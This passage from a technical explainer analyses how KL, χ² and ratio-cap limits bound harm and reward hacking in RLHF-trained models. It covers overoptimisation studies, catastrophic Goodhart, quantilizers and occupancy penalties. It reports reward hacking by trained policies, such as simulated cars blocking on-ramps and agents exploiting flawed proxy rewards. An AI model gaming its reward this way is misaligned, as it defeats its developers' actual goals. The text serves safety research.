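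In a toy simulation, the imitator did far better than its bound. It stood in for a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, and it considered about half a million hypotheses about her choices, with α set to 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it averaged about 487 requests for help per run, which is roughly 4 per cent of the steps where a client wanted a recommendation, and no client left. If all the hypotheses began with equal weight, the theorem's limit for this case is about 2 × 10⁵⁰.

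An agent that maximises reward under this KL limit must also be free not to act. If the minimums add up to 0.98, a policy that always acts incurs a KL divergence of at least 0.02 nats at that step, and a thousand such steps use up a budget of 20 nats. Nobody has tested the combination on a language model, because nobody knows how to compute the top set for one. Cohen and colleagues think several separately trained models might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover every relevant hypothesis.

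### Objections and later work

On the online forum LessWrong, one commenter on the paper objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. Another added that people could sensibly reward a cure for malaria even if it took steps that no human would think of. Cohen and colleagues accept much of this and aim for "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman" performance rather than the best possible.

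One suggestion in the discussion was to apply the KL penalty to summaries of the text as well, since a strange transcript should have a strange summary. But the data-processing inequality implies that summarising the texts of π and π0 in the same way can't increase the divergence between them. The suggestion would add protection only with a separate reference model for summaries that gives strange ones less probability than π0 implies.

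*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a computable algorithm similar to the pessimistic imitator. It takes k models and a number s, which is how many of them the designer hopes are safe, without knowing which ones. It draws a response from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average of all k. After R failed attempts, it abstains. With s = 1, it samples responses in proportion to their minimum probability across the models, much as the pessimistic imitator does.

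For any set of harmful outputs, the algorithm's risk is at most R times the average risk of the safest s models. If those models average one harmful response in a million and R is 10, the algorithm's risk is at most ten in a million, whereas a KL limit of 1 nat would allow 9.5 per cent. Such a sampler could also serve as a base policy. If the modified policy always answers, the sampler would satisfy the ratio condition with M = R relative to the average of the safest s models, which would add ln R nats to the bound.

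The drawback is that the algorithm may often abstain. It does so with probability (1−Z)^R, where Z is found by averaging the s lowest probabilities the models give each response and summing those averages over all responses. At Z = 0.01 and R = 10, it abstains about 90 per cent of the time. Kalai and colleagues call it a crucial limitation that even harmless language models may overlap very little.

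Other work makes the reward estimates pessimistic instead. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a policy trained on a deliberately cautious reward model did better without KL regularisation than with it. Ebtekar and Cohen drop the KL limit and use the switching hypotheses to make the agent cautious. Real rewards in their setting lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of −L, a large loss. At an unprecedented moment, some simple hypotheses predict that loss from then on, and past experience can't rule them out. When the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over. The agent also follows mentors at random times, less and less often, to learn what they know.

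They prove that the agent eventually performs about as well as its best mentor at almost all times, and that its reward-seeking part never triggers a simple kind of event before a mentor has done so. This requires a large L. If the hypotheses that predict disaster have a combined weight of one in a million, L must be about two million to bring the expected value down to −1, and several terms in the limit on lost performance grow with the square of L. The agent also relies on an incomputable Solomonoff-type prior, so, like the pessimistic imitator, it is only a theoretical design.

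## Does a KL limit prevent harm from a faulty reward?

The silent teacher in Cohen and colleagues' experiment exploited a crude reward while staying within a KL limit. The reward models in RLHF have subtler errors, and developers hope a KL limit will keep a policy from exploiting them. Whether it does depends on how much the reward model overrates some of the base policy's rare responses, and on whether those errors are related to true quality.

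### Gold and proxy rewards

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran the experiment that most later work starts from. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at the necessary scale, so the team used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead. Its score was the gold reward, the quantity that training was supposed to raise. They used this model to compare pairs of responses, trained smaller proxy reward models on up to 90,000 of those comparisons, and then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy.

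The proxy reward kept rising as the policy moved away from its starting point, but the gold reward rose and then fell. If d is the square root of KL(π‖π0), the gold gain under reinforcement learning closely followed

R(d) = d · (α − β · ln d),

where α and β are constants fitted to the results. If α is 2.5 times β, for example, the gold reward peaks at 20 nats and is back at its starting level by 148. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold reward held up for longer. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same divergence as the smaller one.

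Those runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the gold reward was no higher at any given divergence. The penalty made the gold reward level off sooner, much as ending the run early would have done. It also produced a higher proxy reward at the same divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to training settings. If it holds generally, a KL penalty can stop a policy before its gold reward peaks but does not improve its responses at a given divergence. A developer without a gold reward also can't tell where that peak is.

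### What later experiments changed

The same rise and fall appears in DPO and related methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) uses GPT-4's preferences as the gold measure and fits the formula above to their results with half the error of a quadratic curve.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the set-up with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and asked how large a KL budget a given amount of preference data can support. In their theoretical model, the gain in true reward is at most

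σ · √( 2 · min{ D, ln(1 + 2am) } ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, m is the number of comparisons and a is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The data term arises because nobody can choose well among responses that appear in no comparison. With 300,000 comparisons and a = 0.001 it is 6.4 nats, and a KL budget above that cannot raise the limit. Doubling the data adds only 0.7 nats. The model treats every response's reward as independent, so it leaves out what a real reward model learns about similar responses. Even so, the measured peaks rose roughly with the square root of ln m for proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, although a plain logarithm fitted the smallest proxy almost as well. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model, and did no reinforcement learning.

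Other results suggest that a KL penalty is more than a form of early stopping. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that periodically replacing the reference model with the latest policy worked better than weakening the penalty. Weakening the penalty on the right schedule has the same theoretical optimum at each stage as replacing the reference, so the choice of reference itself seems to matter.

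A fixed KL distance from π0 may poorly match the region where the reward model is accurate. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compares a KL penalty with a method that keeps the policy's responses similar to those in the reward model's training data. That method avoided over-optimisation even at large divergences, whereas the KL penalty raised gold reward consistently only close to the initial policy. In *ARMOR* (2026), training with a KL coefficient of 0.1 became unstable after a brief improvement, even though the reference was the best model so far. The paper's explanation is that KL(π‖π0) hardly penalises a policy for collapsing onto a few shortcuts that the reference already takes occasionally.

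### Why reward grows with the square root of KL

The square root in these curves has a mathematical explanation. Mroueh and Nitsure, in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, prove that if the reward is sub-Gaussian under π0, then for every policy π

|E_π[r] − E_π0[r]| ≤ σ · √( 2 · KL(π‖π0) ).

A reward with mean μ is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if the average of e^(s(r−μ)) under π0 is at most e^(s²σ²/2) for every number s. Roughly, this means extreme rewards are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

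The proof is short. No policy can do better on the penalised objective than the tilted optimum, so for any λ and any policy within a budget of D,

E_π[r] − μ ≤ λD + λ · ln E_π0[ e^((r−μ)/λ) ] ≤ λD + σ²/(2λ).

The right side is smallest at λ = σ/√(2D), where it equals σ√(2D). Applying the same argument to −r gives the limit on how far the average can fall.

With σ = 1, a budget of 0.5 nats allows a gain of 1 point, 2 nats allow 2 points and 8 nats allow 4, so doubling the gain takes four times the divergence. If the reward is normally distributed, the tilted optimum reaches the limit exactly, so no training algorithm can beat it.

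For a proxy reward, this limit applies to the proxy score, and true reward may rise less. In the 2024 version of the paper, Mroueh limits true reward by subtracting a term for how much the proxy overestimates it. If the overestimate grows in proportion to the divergence, the limit on true reward rises and then falls, much like the gold curves. Mroueh also covers somewhat heavier tails, for which the limit gains a term proportional to D. With even heavier tails, no limit exists.

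### High scores at almost no divergence

A reward is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than every exponential e^(−st) with s > 0 as t grows. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under π0, then for any target score and any KL budget above zero, some policy scores above the target while staying within the budget.

For a constant c and a threshold t, their construction raises the probability of a reward above t to c/t and leaves the relative probabilities within each side of the threshold unchanged. This is the same two-group policy that reached the ceiling on q for rare harms. Rewards above t now contribute more than c to the average. The divergence is at most about (c/t) · ln(1/p_t), where p_t is the probability of exceeding t under π0. For a heavy tail, ln(1/p_t) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises.

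Suppose that under π0 the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for every t of at least 1. Its average is then 1.5, and rewards above t average 1.5t. Setting c = 10 gives these policies:

| Threshold t | Chance of exceeding t under π0 | Chance under π | Average reward under π | KL(π‖π0), in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | One in a million | 10% | 16.4 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | One in a billion | 1% | 16.5 | 0.15 |
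| 10,000 | One in a trillion | 0.1% | 16.5 | 0.020 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | 16.5 | 0.0003 |

The average reward can be made arbitrarily high. With c = 1,000 and t = 1,000,000, it is about 1,500 and the divergence is 0.034 nats. If the tail were exponential, with p_t = e^(−t), the policies with c = 10 would have a divergence of about 10 nats at every high threshold.

The proxy reward can be written as U = V + X, where V is true utility and X is the reward model's error. If the heavy tail comes from X, and V is sub-Gaussian with σ = 1, the square-root bound means that the average of V can change by at most 0.20 at t = 10,000 and by at most 0.024 at t = 1,000,000. True utility has hardly changed, although the average proxy reward is 11 times as high as before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes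 a target. The name is a little misleading, because in this limit the optimisation leaves true utility unchanged rather than making it collapse.

The result applies to language models because they generate a response one token at a time and the reward depends only on the finished text. Any distribution over finished texts can therefore be turned into next-token probabilities.

Under heavy-tailed error, an extreme score is also almost no evidence of quality. *Whether or Where?* (2026) explains this by comparing combinations of quality and error that give the same score. If the response is one unit better, the error must be one unit smaller. When the tail is heavy, a slightly smaller extreme error is hardly more probable than a slightly larger one, so the best estimate of quality returns to what it was before anyone saw the score.

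Training might not find such a policy. At t = 10,000, the extreme responses have a probability of one in a trillion under π0, so ordinary sampling would almost never produce one, and training would have to reach them through a series of responses with steadily rising rewards. Kwa and colleagues also point out that other kinds of policies can score highly. They think that under a KL penalty, reward and divergence are more likely to both grow without limit, in which case utility might grow too.

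### When the error is light-tailed

There is a positive theorem as well. If V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then the average V of the tilted optimum grows without limit as λ falls to zero. (The formal statement leaves out independence, but Kwa and colleagues say in their discussion that the theorem needs it.)

When the error X is independent of the true utility V, it does not affect how V is distributed under the optimal policy, because that policy weights each response by e^(U/λ), which is e^(V/λ) times e^(X/λ). At a given λ, the policy therefore achieves the same true utility as it would with a perfect reward, but it moves further from π0 to do so. This holds at every λ only if the upper tails are lighter than exponential. With an exponential tail, the normalising constant Z becomes infinite once λ is small enough, and no optimum exists.

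Suppose true utility V and error X are normal with standard deviations of 1 and 2. At λ = 0.5, true utility rises by 2 and the error by 8, so the score rises by 10. The divergence is 10 nats, whereas a perfect reward would have produced the same true gain at 2 nats. The policy has still improved, although four-fifths of the apparent improvement is error.

Light tails are not enough if the error depends on utility, V. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every value of V, so the proxy looks unbiased, but the highest scores come almost entirely from the noisy responses. As selection for a high score gets stronger, the average of V approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. They give the limit as 0, but selection still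 favours noisy responses with V near 1. If the noisy responses were instead those with V between −3 and −2, strong enough optimisation would push the average down to −2. By the square-root bound, that would take a KL divergence of at least 2 nats.

Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence may be why gold reward fell in the 2022 experiments, though they can't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors. Gao and colleagues similarly suggested that the decline may happen because a proxy learns that longer answers are better, which is true in its training data but false for the much longer answers that optimisation produces.

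### How heavy are the tails of real reward models?

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Pythia's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's texts looked roughly normally distributed. The distribution of Starling's scores on random tokens was ambiguous, but random tokens are a poor stand-in for a real base policy.

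They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one scored about 2.2 with Starling, against an average of about −0.3 for Llama's ordinary text, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1 per cent of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only 0.026 in average reward, which is far less reward per nat than in the heavy-tailed example.

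Newer evidence is similar but limited. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) shows two sets of 5,000 scores from Skywork-Reward-V2, a more recent reward model, whose upper tails are close to a truncated normal distribution. Aouad and colleagues plotted their gold model's scores on four prompts, and the longer tail was on the low side in all four.

Estimates of tail shape are easy to get wrong. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) notes that Kwa and colleagues neither fitted a parametric model of the tail nor checked how stable its parameters were. Sample size is a more basic problem. Under a KL limit of 10 nats, a policy can produce only the top-scoring 1 in 22,000 of π0's responses. A sample of 16,000 responses from π0 contains fewer than one of these on average, so it gives little information about the rewards such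 a policy would receive. A light-tailed score also doesn't prove that the error is light-tailed, because extreme values of V and X could cancel, though this would be unusual.

A model with a finite context can produce only finitely many texts, so its rewards are bounded and, strictly speaking, cannot be heavy-tailed. But the bound must be low to limit the gain from a faulty reward. For the reward in the table, a cap of 10,000 would still allow a gain of 10 points at a KL divergence of 0.02 nats, whereas a cap of 10 would cut that gain to less than 0.2.

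A low cap can make the reward less accurate. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and an agent with clipped rewards would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. Measurements on chat reward models are therefore not very reassuring for agents whose reward is an outcome in the world. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) keep the heavy-tailed reward and replace the KL divergence instead.

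### Unchanged utility and a misleading score

If KL(π‖π0) is near zero and true utility is light-tailed under π0, average utility must be close to what it was. These conditions don't guarantee that the proxy reward is accurate near π0. The score could rise from 1.5 to 16.5 at 0.02 nats while the model stayed about as good as before. A developer might mistake this for a real improvement, reasoning that such a small change couldn't have taken the policy outside the region where the reward model works. Reading samples might not reveal the problem, since 999 in 1,000 responses would be ordinary.

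The guarantee about utility also depends on the lower tail of utility, where the worst harms are. Suppose that under π0 the loss from a response exceeds t with probability 1/t³. Applying the same construction to this tail gives a policy only 0.02 nats away with an average loss of 16.5, compared with 1.5 under π0. Training would move towards that policy only if the faulty reward favoured those losses, but the KL limit would not prevent that move.

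Even when losses are bounded, σ can be far larger than the standard deviation a developer would measure. Suppose a harm adds 1,000 points of loss and happens once in a million responses. The standard deviation of the loss is 1 point, but the smallest σ that meets the sub-Gaussian definition is about 190. A developer who used σ = 1 in the square-root bound would conclude that a KL limit of 0.1 nats keeps the rise in average loss below 0.45 points. Under the exact two-outcome bound, the harm could happen in up to 1.2 per cent of responses, which would make the average loss 12 points.

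## Would another divergence give a stronger guarantee?

KL divergence allows rare harms to become common because it weights each likelihood ratio only by its logarithm. Divergences that give large ratios more weight set much lower limits on harm, but they are harder to estimate and restrict harmless changes along with dangerous ones.

### How stricter measures limit harm

Write w for the likelihood ratio π(y)/π0(y). If w never exceeds M, then π(y) is at most M·π0(y) for every harmful response, and adding these up gives

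q ≤ M·p.

The χ² divergence is the variance of w under π0, or E_π0[(w−1)²]. Let h be 1 for a harmful response and 0 for any other. The rise in harm is then

q − p = E_π0[ (w−1)·(h−p) ].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the two average squares. The average square of w−1 is χ² and that of h−p is p(1−p), so

q ≤ p + √( p(1−p)·χ² ).

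The policy that scales up every harmful response by the same factor reaches this limit exactly, as it did for KL.

Rényi divergences fill the space between KL divergence and the ratio cap. For an order k above 1, a generalisation of Cauchy–Schwarz called Hölder's inequality gives

q ≤ ( p·e^(D_k) )^((k−1)/k),

where D_k is the Rényi divergence of π from π0. At k = 2, D_k equals ln(1 + χ²). As k grows, the exponent approaches 1 and the formula turns into M·p. As k falls towards 1 the exponent approaches zero and the formula stops limiting anything, so for KL itself the exact two-outcome bound is the one to use.

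The table gives the largest number of harmful responses per million that each measure allows when π0 produces one per million. In each row, all four measures have the same limit in nats.

| Limit | KL | Order 2 (χ²) | Order 10 | Largest log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 12,000 | 325 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| 1 nat | 95,000 | 1,300 | 9.8 | 2.7 |
| 10 nats | 760,000 | 148,000 | 32,000 | 22,000 |

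The rows put KL at a slight disadvantage, because the Rényi divergence between two policies never falls as the order rises. A policy that meets a 1-nat KL limit may far exceed a 1-nat limit on the log ratio. Applying every measure to the same policy avoids this problem.

### Best-of-n sampling

In best-of-n sampling, a developer draws n responses from π0, scores them with the reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. The model doesn't change, but the procedure as a whole is a modified policy.

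Suppose no two responses have the same score, and let u be the fraction of π0's responses that score lower than a given one. The best of n draws has the likelihood ratio n·u^(n−1), which is at most n. Averaging its logarithm gives a KL divergence of

ln n − (n−1)/n.

If scores can tie, this is an upper limit. For n = 1,000 it is 5.9 nats. The other measures follow from the same ratio:

| Measure | Value for best-of-1,000 | Largest q if p is one in a million |
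|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 5.9 nats | 48% |
| χ² divergence | 499 | 2.2% |
| Rényi divergence of order 10 | 6.7 nats | 0.16% |
| Largest ratio | 1,000 | 0.10% |

The ratio cap is very close to the true worst-case rate. Best-of-n can return a harmful response only if at least one of its n draws is harmful. Even if the reward model scores harmful responses above all others, best-of-n returns one in only 0.09995 per cent of cases. A developer who knew only the KL divergence would have to allow for a rate nearly 500 times as high.

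This guarantee needs no assumption about the reward model, but it requires 1,000 samples per answer. Developers can avoid this sampling by training a network to imitate the selected responses, but the cap doesn't apply to that network, because imitation can introduce new harms.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed a policy around the ratio cap and called it a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents it as an alternative to maximising expected utility and gives the example of a system that is told to make money on the stock market and does not account for whether it causes a crash.

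A quantilizer ranks actions by the proxy reward and chooses at random from the top fraction f, in proportion to their base probabilities. With f = 0.1, it picks from the top tenth, by proxy reward, of what the base policy would do. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's results that no action becomes more than 1/f times as likely as under the base policy, and that the quantilizer's average cost is therefore at most 1/f times the base policy's for any cost that is never negative. The bound holds even if the designer doesn't know what the cost is.

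Taylor also proved that no other policy offers a better guarantee of this kind. If we know only the cost's average k under the base policy, the worst case puts the whole cost on the action whose probability has grown by the largest factor. If that factor is M, the policy's expected cost can reach M·k, whatever probabilities it gives the other actions. Among policies with the same M, the quantilizer has the highest proxy reward and therefore the best worst case.

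The proof fails if the proxy can underestimate the true reward without limit. The demonstrators' average might look acceptable only because one rare, very valuable action offsets steady losses. A quantilizer could drop that action and keep the losses. Carey shows that if the proxy's error has no limit in either direction, only plain imitation has any guarantee. If the proxy can underestimate by at most c, the policy with the best guarantee has a lower limit of

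E[proxy reward] − k/f − c·(1−f)/f.

With f = 0.1, k = 1 and c = 2, the true reward could be 28 points below the proxy reward.

Carey tested quantilizers on a car that has to climb a hill, a hopping robot and a game of pinball, each with a proxy reward that an agent could exploit. In pinball, for instance, an agent can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the true reward penalises. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the proxy and did worse than the quantilizers in all three tasks. But the quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, with f = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. Pinball was the only task that met the theorem's condition. The quantilizers were networks that Carey trained to copy the top-ranked demonstrations, so they only approximated the policy in the theorem. The top 1 per cent of the 380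 pinball games is about four games.

Repeated choices multiply the ratio between an action's probability under the agent's policy and under the base policy. If an agent picks from the top tenth of actions at each of six steps, a particular sequence of six actions can become a million times as likely as under the base policy, which would make a one-in-a-million disaster certain. If the agent ranks complete plans and chooses once, no plan becomes more than ten times as likely, but the agent has to sample whole plans from the base policy before it acts.

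The base policy must also be very safe to begin with, because a factor of 1,000 is acceptable when p is one in a million but useless when p is 1 per cent.

### Why total variation does worse

A total variation limit of 0.1 lets q rise by 10 percentage points however small p is. The limit also has a bad effect on an optimiser, because only reward-maximising actions gain probability under it, as Cohen and colleagues prove. Moving a percentage point of probability to a slightly better action uses as much of the limit as moving it to the best one, so the optimiser gives the best action all the probability it moves.

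The three answers to a factual question from the first section show this. Under π0, the plain answer has a probability of 70 per cent, the polished one 29 per cent and the one with the invented citation 1 per cent. Their rewards are 0, 1 and 3. With a total variation limit of 0.1, the best policy moves 10 percentage points from the plain answer to the one with the invented citation, which rises to 11 per cent, and leaves the polished answer at 29 per cent. That policy's KL divergence from π0 is 0.17 nats. With a KL limit of 0.17 nats, the best policy raises the polished answer to 45 per cent and the one with the invented citation to 8 per cent.

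The difference is larger for rarer outcomes. If π0 invented a citation once in a million answers, the total variation limit would still allow invented citations in 10 per cent of answers, while the KL cap would allow them in at most 1.9 per cent.

### A lower bound on true reward

The χ² divergence can also limit the damage from a faulty reward. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) observe in *Correlated Proxies* that designers choose a proxy because it tracks what they want under familiar behaviour. In ordinary traffic, for example, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But when they trained autonomous cars to raise average speed, the cars learned to block the on-ramps so that motorway traffic could flow freely, while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

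They call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r, with r above zero, over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. Let G_proxy and G_true be the changes in average proxy and true reward, each in standard deviations under the base policy. Then

G_true ≥ ( G_proxy − √( (1−r²)·χ² ) ) / r.

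We can prove this by standardising both rewards. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus an error with variance 1−r² under π0. By the same Cauchy–Schwarz step as before, changing the policy can raise the average error by at most √((1−r²)·χ²). Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, the error can account for at most 0.6 standard deviations. If the proxy rose by 0.9, the true reward rose by at least 0.375. If the proxy rose by only 0.5, the true reward may have fallen by up to 0.125. A policy with a positive bound may not exist, and Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases where none does even though both rewards could improve together.

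The argument needs only the reward to have finite variance, so it covers many heavy-tailed rewards that a KL limit cannot control. In the previous section's heavy-tailed example, the policy that raised the average reward from 1.5 to 16.5 at a KL divergence of 0.02 nats has a χ² divergence of a million. A χ² limit of 1 would have kept the rise below 0.9 points.

A developer can measure the proxy gain, but has to estimate r from a sample of true rewards. Suppose the proxy matches the true reward except that it ignores a harm that occurs once in a million responses and lowers the true reward by 1,000 points. If ordinary variation in the reward has a standard deviation of 1, the true correlation is 0.71. A sample of 10,000 responses would almost certainly contain no case of the harm, and the estimated correlation would then be 1. Because the penalty is proportional to √(1−r²), the developer would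 calculate a penalty of zero.

### Similar actions, different outcomes

The χ² divergence in this bound compares occupancy measures, the share of time each policy spends taking each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The usual KL penalty compares the two policies' action probabilities in each state that π reaches. The two divergences can differ greatly for an agent in a changing environment.

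Suppose an agent maintains a machine that breaks permanently if neglected. At each step, π0 neglects a working machine 1 per cent of the time and π does so 2 per cent of the time, which gives a divergence of 0.004 nats per step. If each step counts for 0.99 times as much as the one before, the machine is broken for 50 per cent of the weighted time under π0 and 66 per cent under π. If neglect is rarer and the horizon is longer, the divergence per step can shrink towards zero while switching from π0 to π still raises the broken share from a half to two-thirds.

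Laidlaw and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove that no penalty on the average divergence between action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in true reward. The result covers KL, χ² and every other divergence in the same family. In their simulation of a diabetes patient, a policy that usually gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy left glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

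Averaging over steps causes much of this failure. In the machine example, the KL divergence summed over the weighted steps is 0.13 nats, and the divergence between the two distributions of machine states is 0.06 nats. The data-processing inequality guarantees that the sum is always at least as large as the divergence between the states. A limit on a whole episode's KL therefore also limits the change in outcomes, but only weakly for rare outcomes.

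When a chatbot writes a single response, the total KL divergence between action probabilities equals the KL divergence between occupancy measures, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. This no longer holds for agents that use tools or talk to people over many turns, because other parties' responses are partly random and different actions can lead to the same situation.

Laidlaw and colleagues penalised occupancy divergence by training a second network to tell the two policies' states and actions apart, then using its output to estimate the ratio. They compared the penalties in five environments. In the RLHF test, a large reward model supplied the true reward and a smaller one supplied the proxy. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the best coefficient for each method. Higher is better.

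| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | RLHF | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Action KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Action χ² | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| State occupancy KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| State occupancy χ² | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
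| State-action occupancy KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| State-action occupancy χ² | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that came from optimising the proxy alone. Penalising occupancy instead of actions helped most for glucose, where the action penalties did no better than the base policy and the occupancy penalties recovered most of the possible gain. Switching from KL to χ² made less difference and didn't always help. For RLHF it improved the result by 0.13 points, while the standard deviation across the KL runs was 0.27. Laidlaw and colleagues also chose each coefficient using the true reward, which a developer normally can't see. In practice, their more useful finding is that χ² and occupancy penalties tended to work over a wider range of coefficients.

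### χ² preference optimisation

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) add the χ² divergence to direct preference optimisation (DPO) by changing one line. Their method, χPO, replaces the log w that DPO compares between the two responses with w + log w, and clips very large differences. The added w corresponds to adding half the χ² divergence to the KL penalty.

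Adding the χ² term lowers the limit on how much a high reward can raise a response's probability. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimum under a KL penalty can multiply a probability by nearly e^(R/λ), while the optimum under the mixed penalty can multiply it by at most about 1 + R/λ. With R = 1 and λ = 0.1, these factors are about 22,000 and 11. If a faulty reward gives 1 to a harmful response that has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference policy, and 0 to everything else, the KL optimum produces that response 2.2 per cent of the time and the mixed optimum about nine times in a million. So when the reward is bounded, a χ² penalty caps the probability ratio without a separate constraint. The cap applies to the exact optimum, and a network trained only to near the optimum could still exceed it on rare responses.

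Huang and colleagues use a four-action example to show why this helps when preference data are thin. A reliable action has base probability 1/2 and reward 0.5. Two rare actions each have probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons, and one has reward 1 and the other reward 0. The fourth action has the remaining probability and reward 0. With n = 100, about 13 per cent of datasets contain neither rare action, and the fitted reward model may then swap their rewards.

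At λ = 0.1, the KL-penalised policy chooses the bad rare action 60 per cent of the time and averages a true reward of 0.20, compared with 3 per cent and 0.47 for the χPO policy. Some of that gap comes from the choice of coefficient, since the KL policy reaches 0.42 at its best λ, about 0.22. Huang and colleagues prove that the KL method's disadvantage grows with more data, and give a more elaborate example in which it fails with every coefficient.

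Their main theorem compares χPO with any alternative policy π′. The shortfall in average true reward is at most proportional to

√( (1 + χ²(π′‖π0)) / n ),

if the coefficient suits π′. The data therefore only have to cover the policy one hopes to match, whereas DPO needs data that cover every policy it might choose. The constant in front includes e^(2R), which is already 22,000 when rewards span 5 points, and the theorem assumes that people's preferences follow a particular statistical model. It also concerns average reward, so a rare catastrophe could fit within the permitted shortfall.

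Laidlaw and colleagues' RLHF experiment separately tests the same idea, since it applies a χ² penalty during reinforcement learning. The χ² penalty did only slightly better than KL, which suggests that its advantage in ordinary quality is modest, at least when a developer can tune both penalties well.

### What the stronger measures cost

At the same KL divergence, a policy under a ratio cap earns less reward than the tilted optimum. Suppose the reward is normally distributed under π0 with a standard deviation of 1. A quantilizer that picks from the top 0.1 per cent gains 3.4 points at a KL divergence of 6.9 nats, and the tilted policy could gain 3.7 points at that divergence.

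The comparison reverses if the developer fixes the guarantee instead. Keeping the probability of a one-in-a-million harm below 0.1 per cent requires a KL budget of about 0.006 nats, which allows a gain of only 0.11 points. A χ² limit that gives the same guarantee allows up to 1 point, and a ratio cap of 1,000 allows the quantilizer's full 3.4. The KL budget allows the least gain because a budget small enough to rule out the harmful policy also rules out nearly all other change.

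Estimation is a more serious obstacle. Suppose a harm has probability one in a billion under π0 and one in 10,000 under π, and the policies otherwise agree. The χ² divergence is then about 10. A developer can estimate it by sampling responses from π and averaging w − 1. In about nine out of ten samples of 1,000 responses, the harm doesn't appear and the estimate is close to zero. In the rest, even one harmful response, with w = 100,000, pushes the estimate to about 100 or more, so no sample of this size gives an estimate near 10. A ratio cap is even harder to check, because it concerns the largest ratio over all possible responses. A developer has to build the cap into the procedure, as best-of-n does, or settle for the statistical version described in a later section.

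The stricter measures are also very sensitive to tiny base probabilities, whether or not the response is harmful. Suppose π0 uses a new, harmless tool-call format once in a trillion responses, and training teaches π to use it 1 per cent of the time. The KL divergence is 0.22 nats, but χ² is 100 million and the largest ratio is 10 billion. If the true base probability were a hundred times higher, KL would fall by only 0.05 nats, while χ² would fall a hundredfold. The stricter measures therefore depend on probabilities that language models estimate poorly. Supervised fine-tuning on examples of the new format would make it common enough in the reference model to avoid this problem, but the developer would then have to measure p again for the new reference model.

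## Do the bounds survive long sequences and repeated updates?

Trust-region methods limit how far a policy can move in one training update. They measure KL divergence from the policy just before the update, not from the original base policy π0, so many small updates can add up to a large change, as can successive stages of fine-tuning. Their theorems bound how much reward or cost can worsen in an update that stays inside the trust region, the set of policies close to the current one. These bounds weaken quickly as episodes get longer, and at the episode lengths and step sizes developers use, they are often too loose to guarantee anything.

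### Judging a new policy from old data

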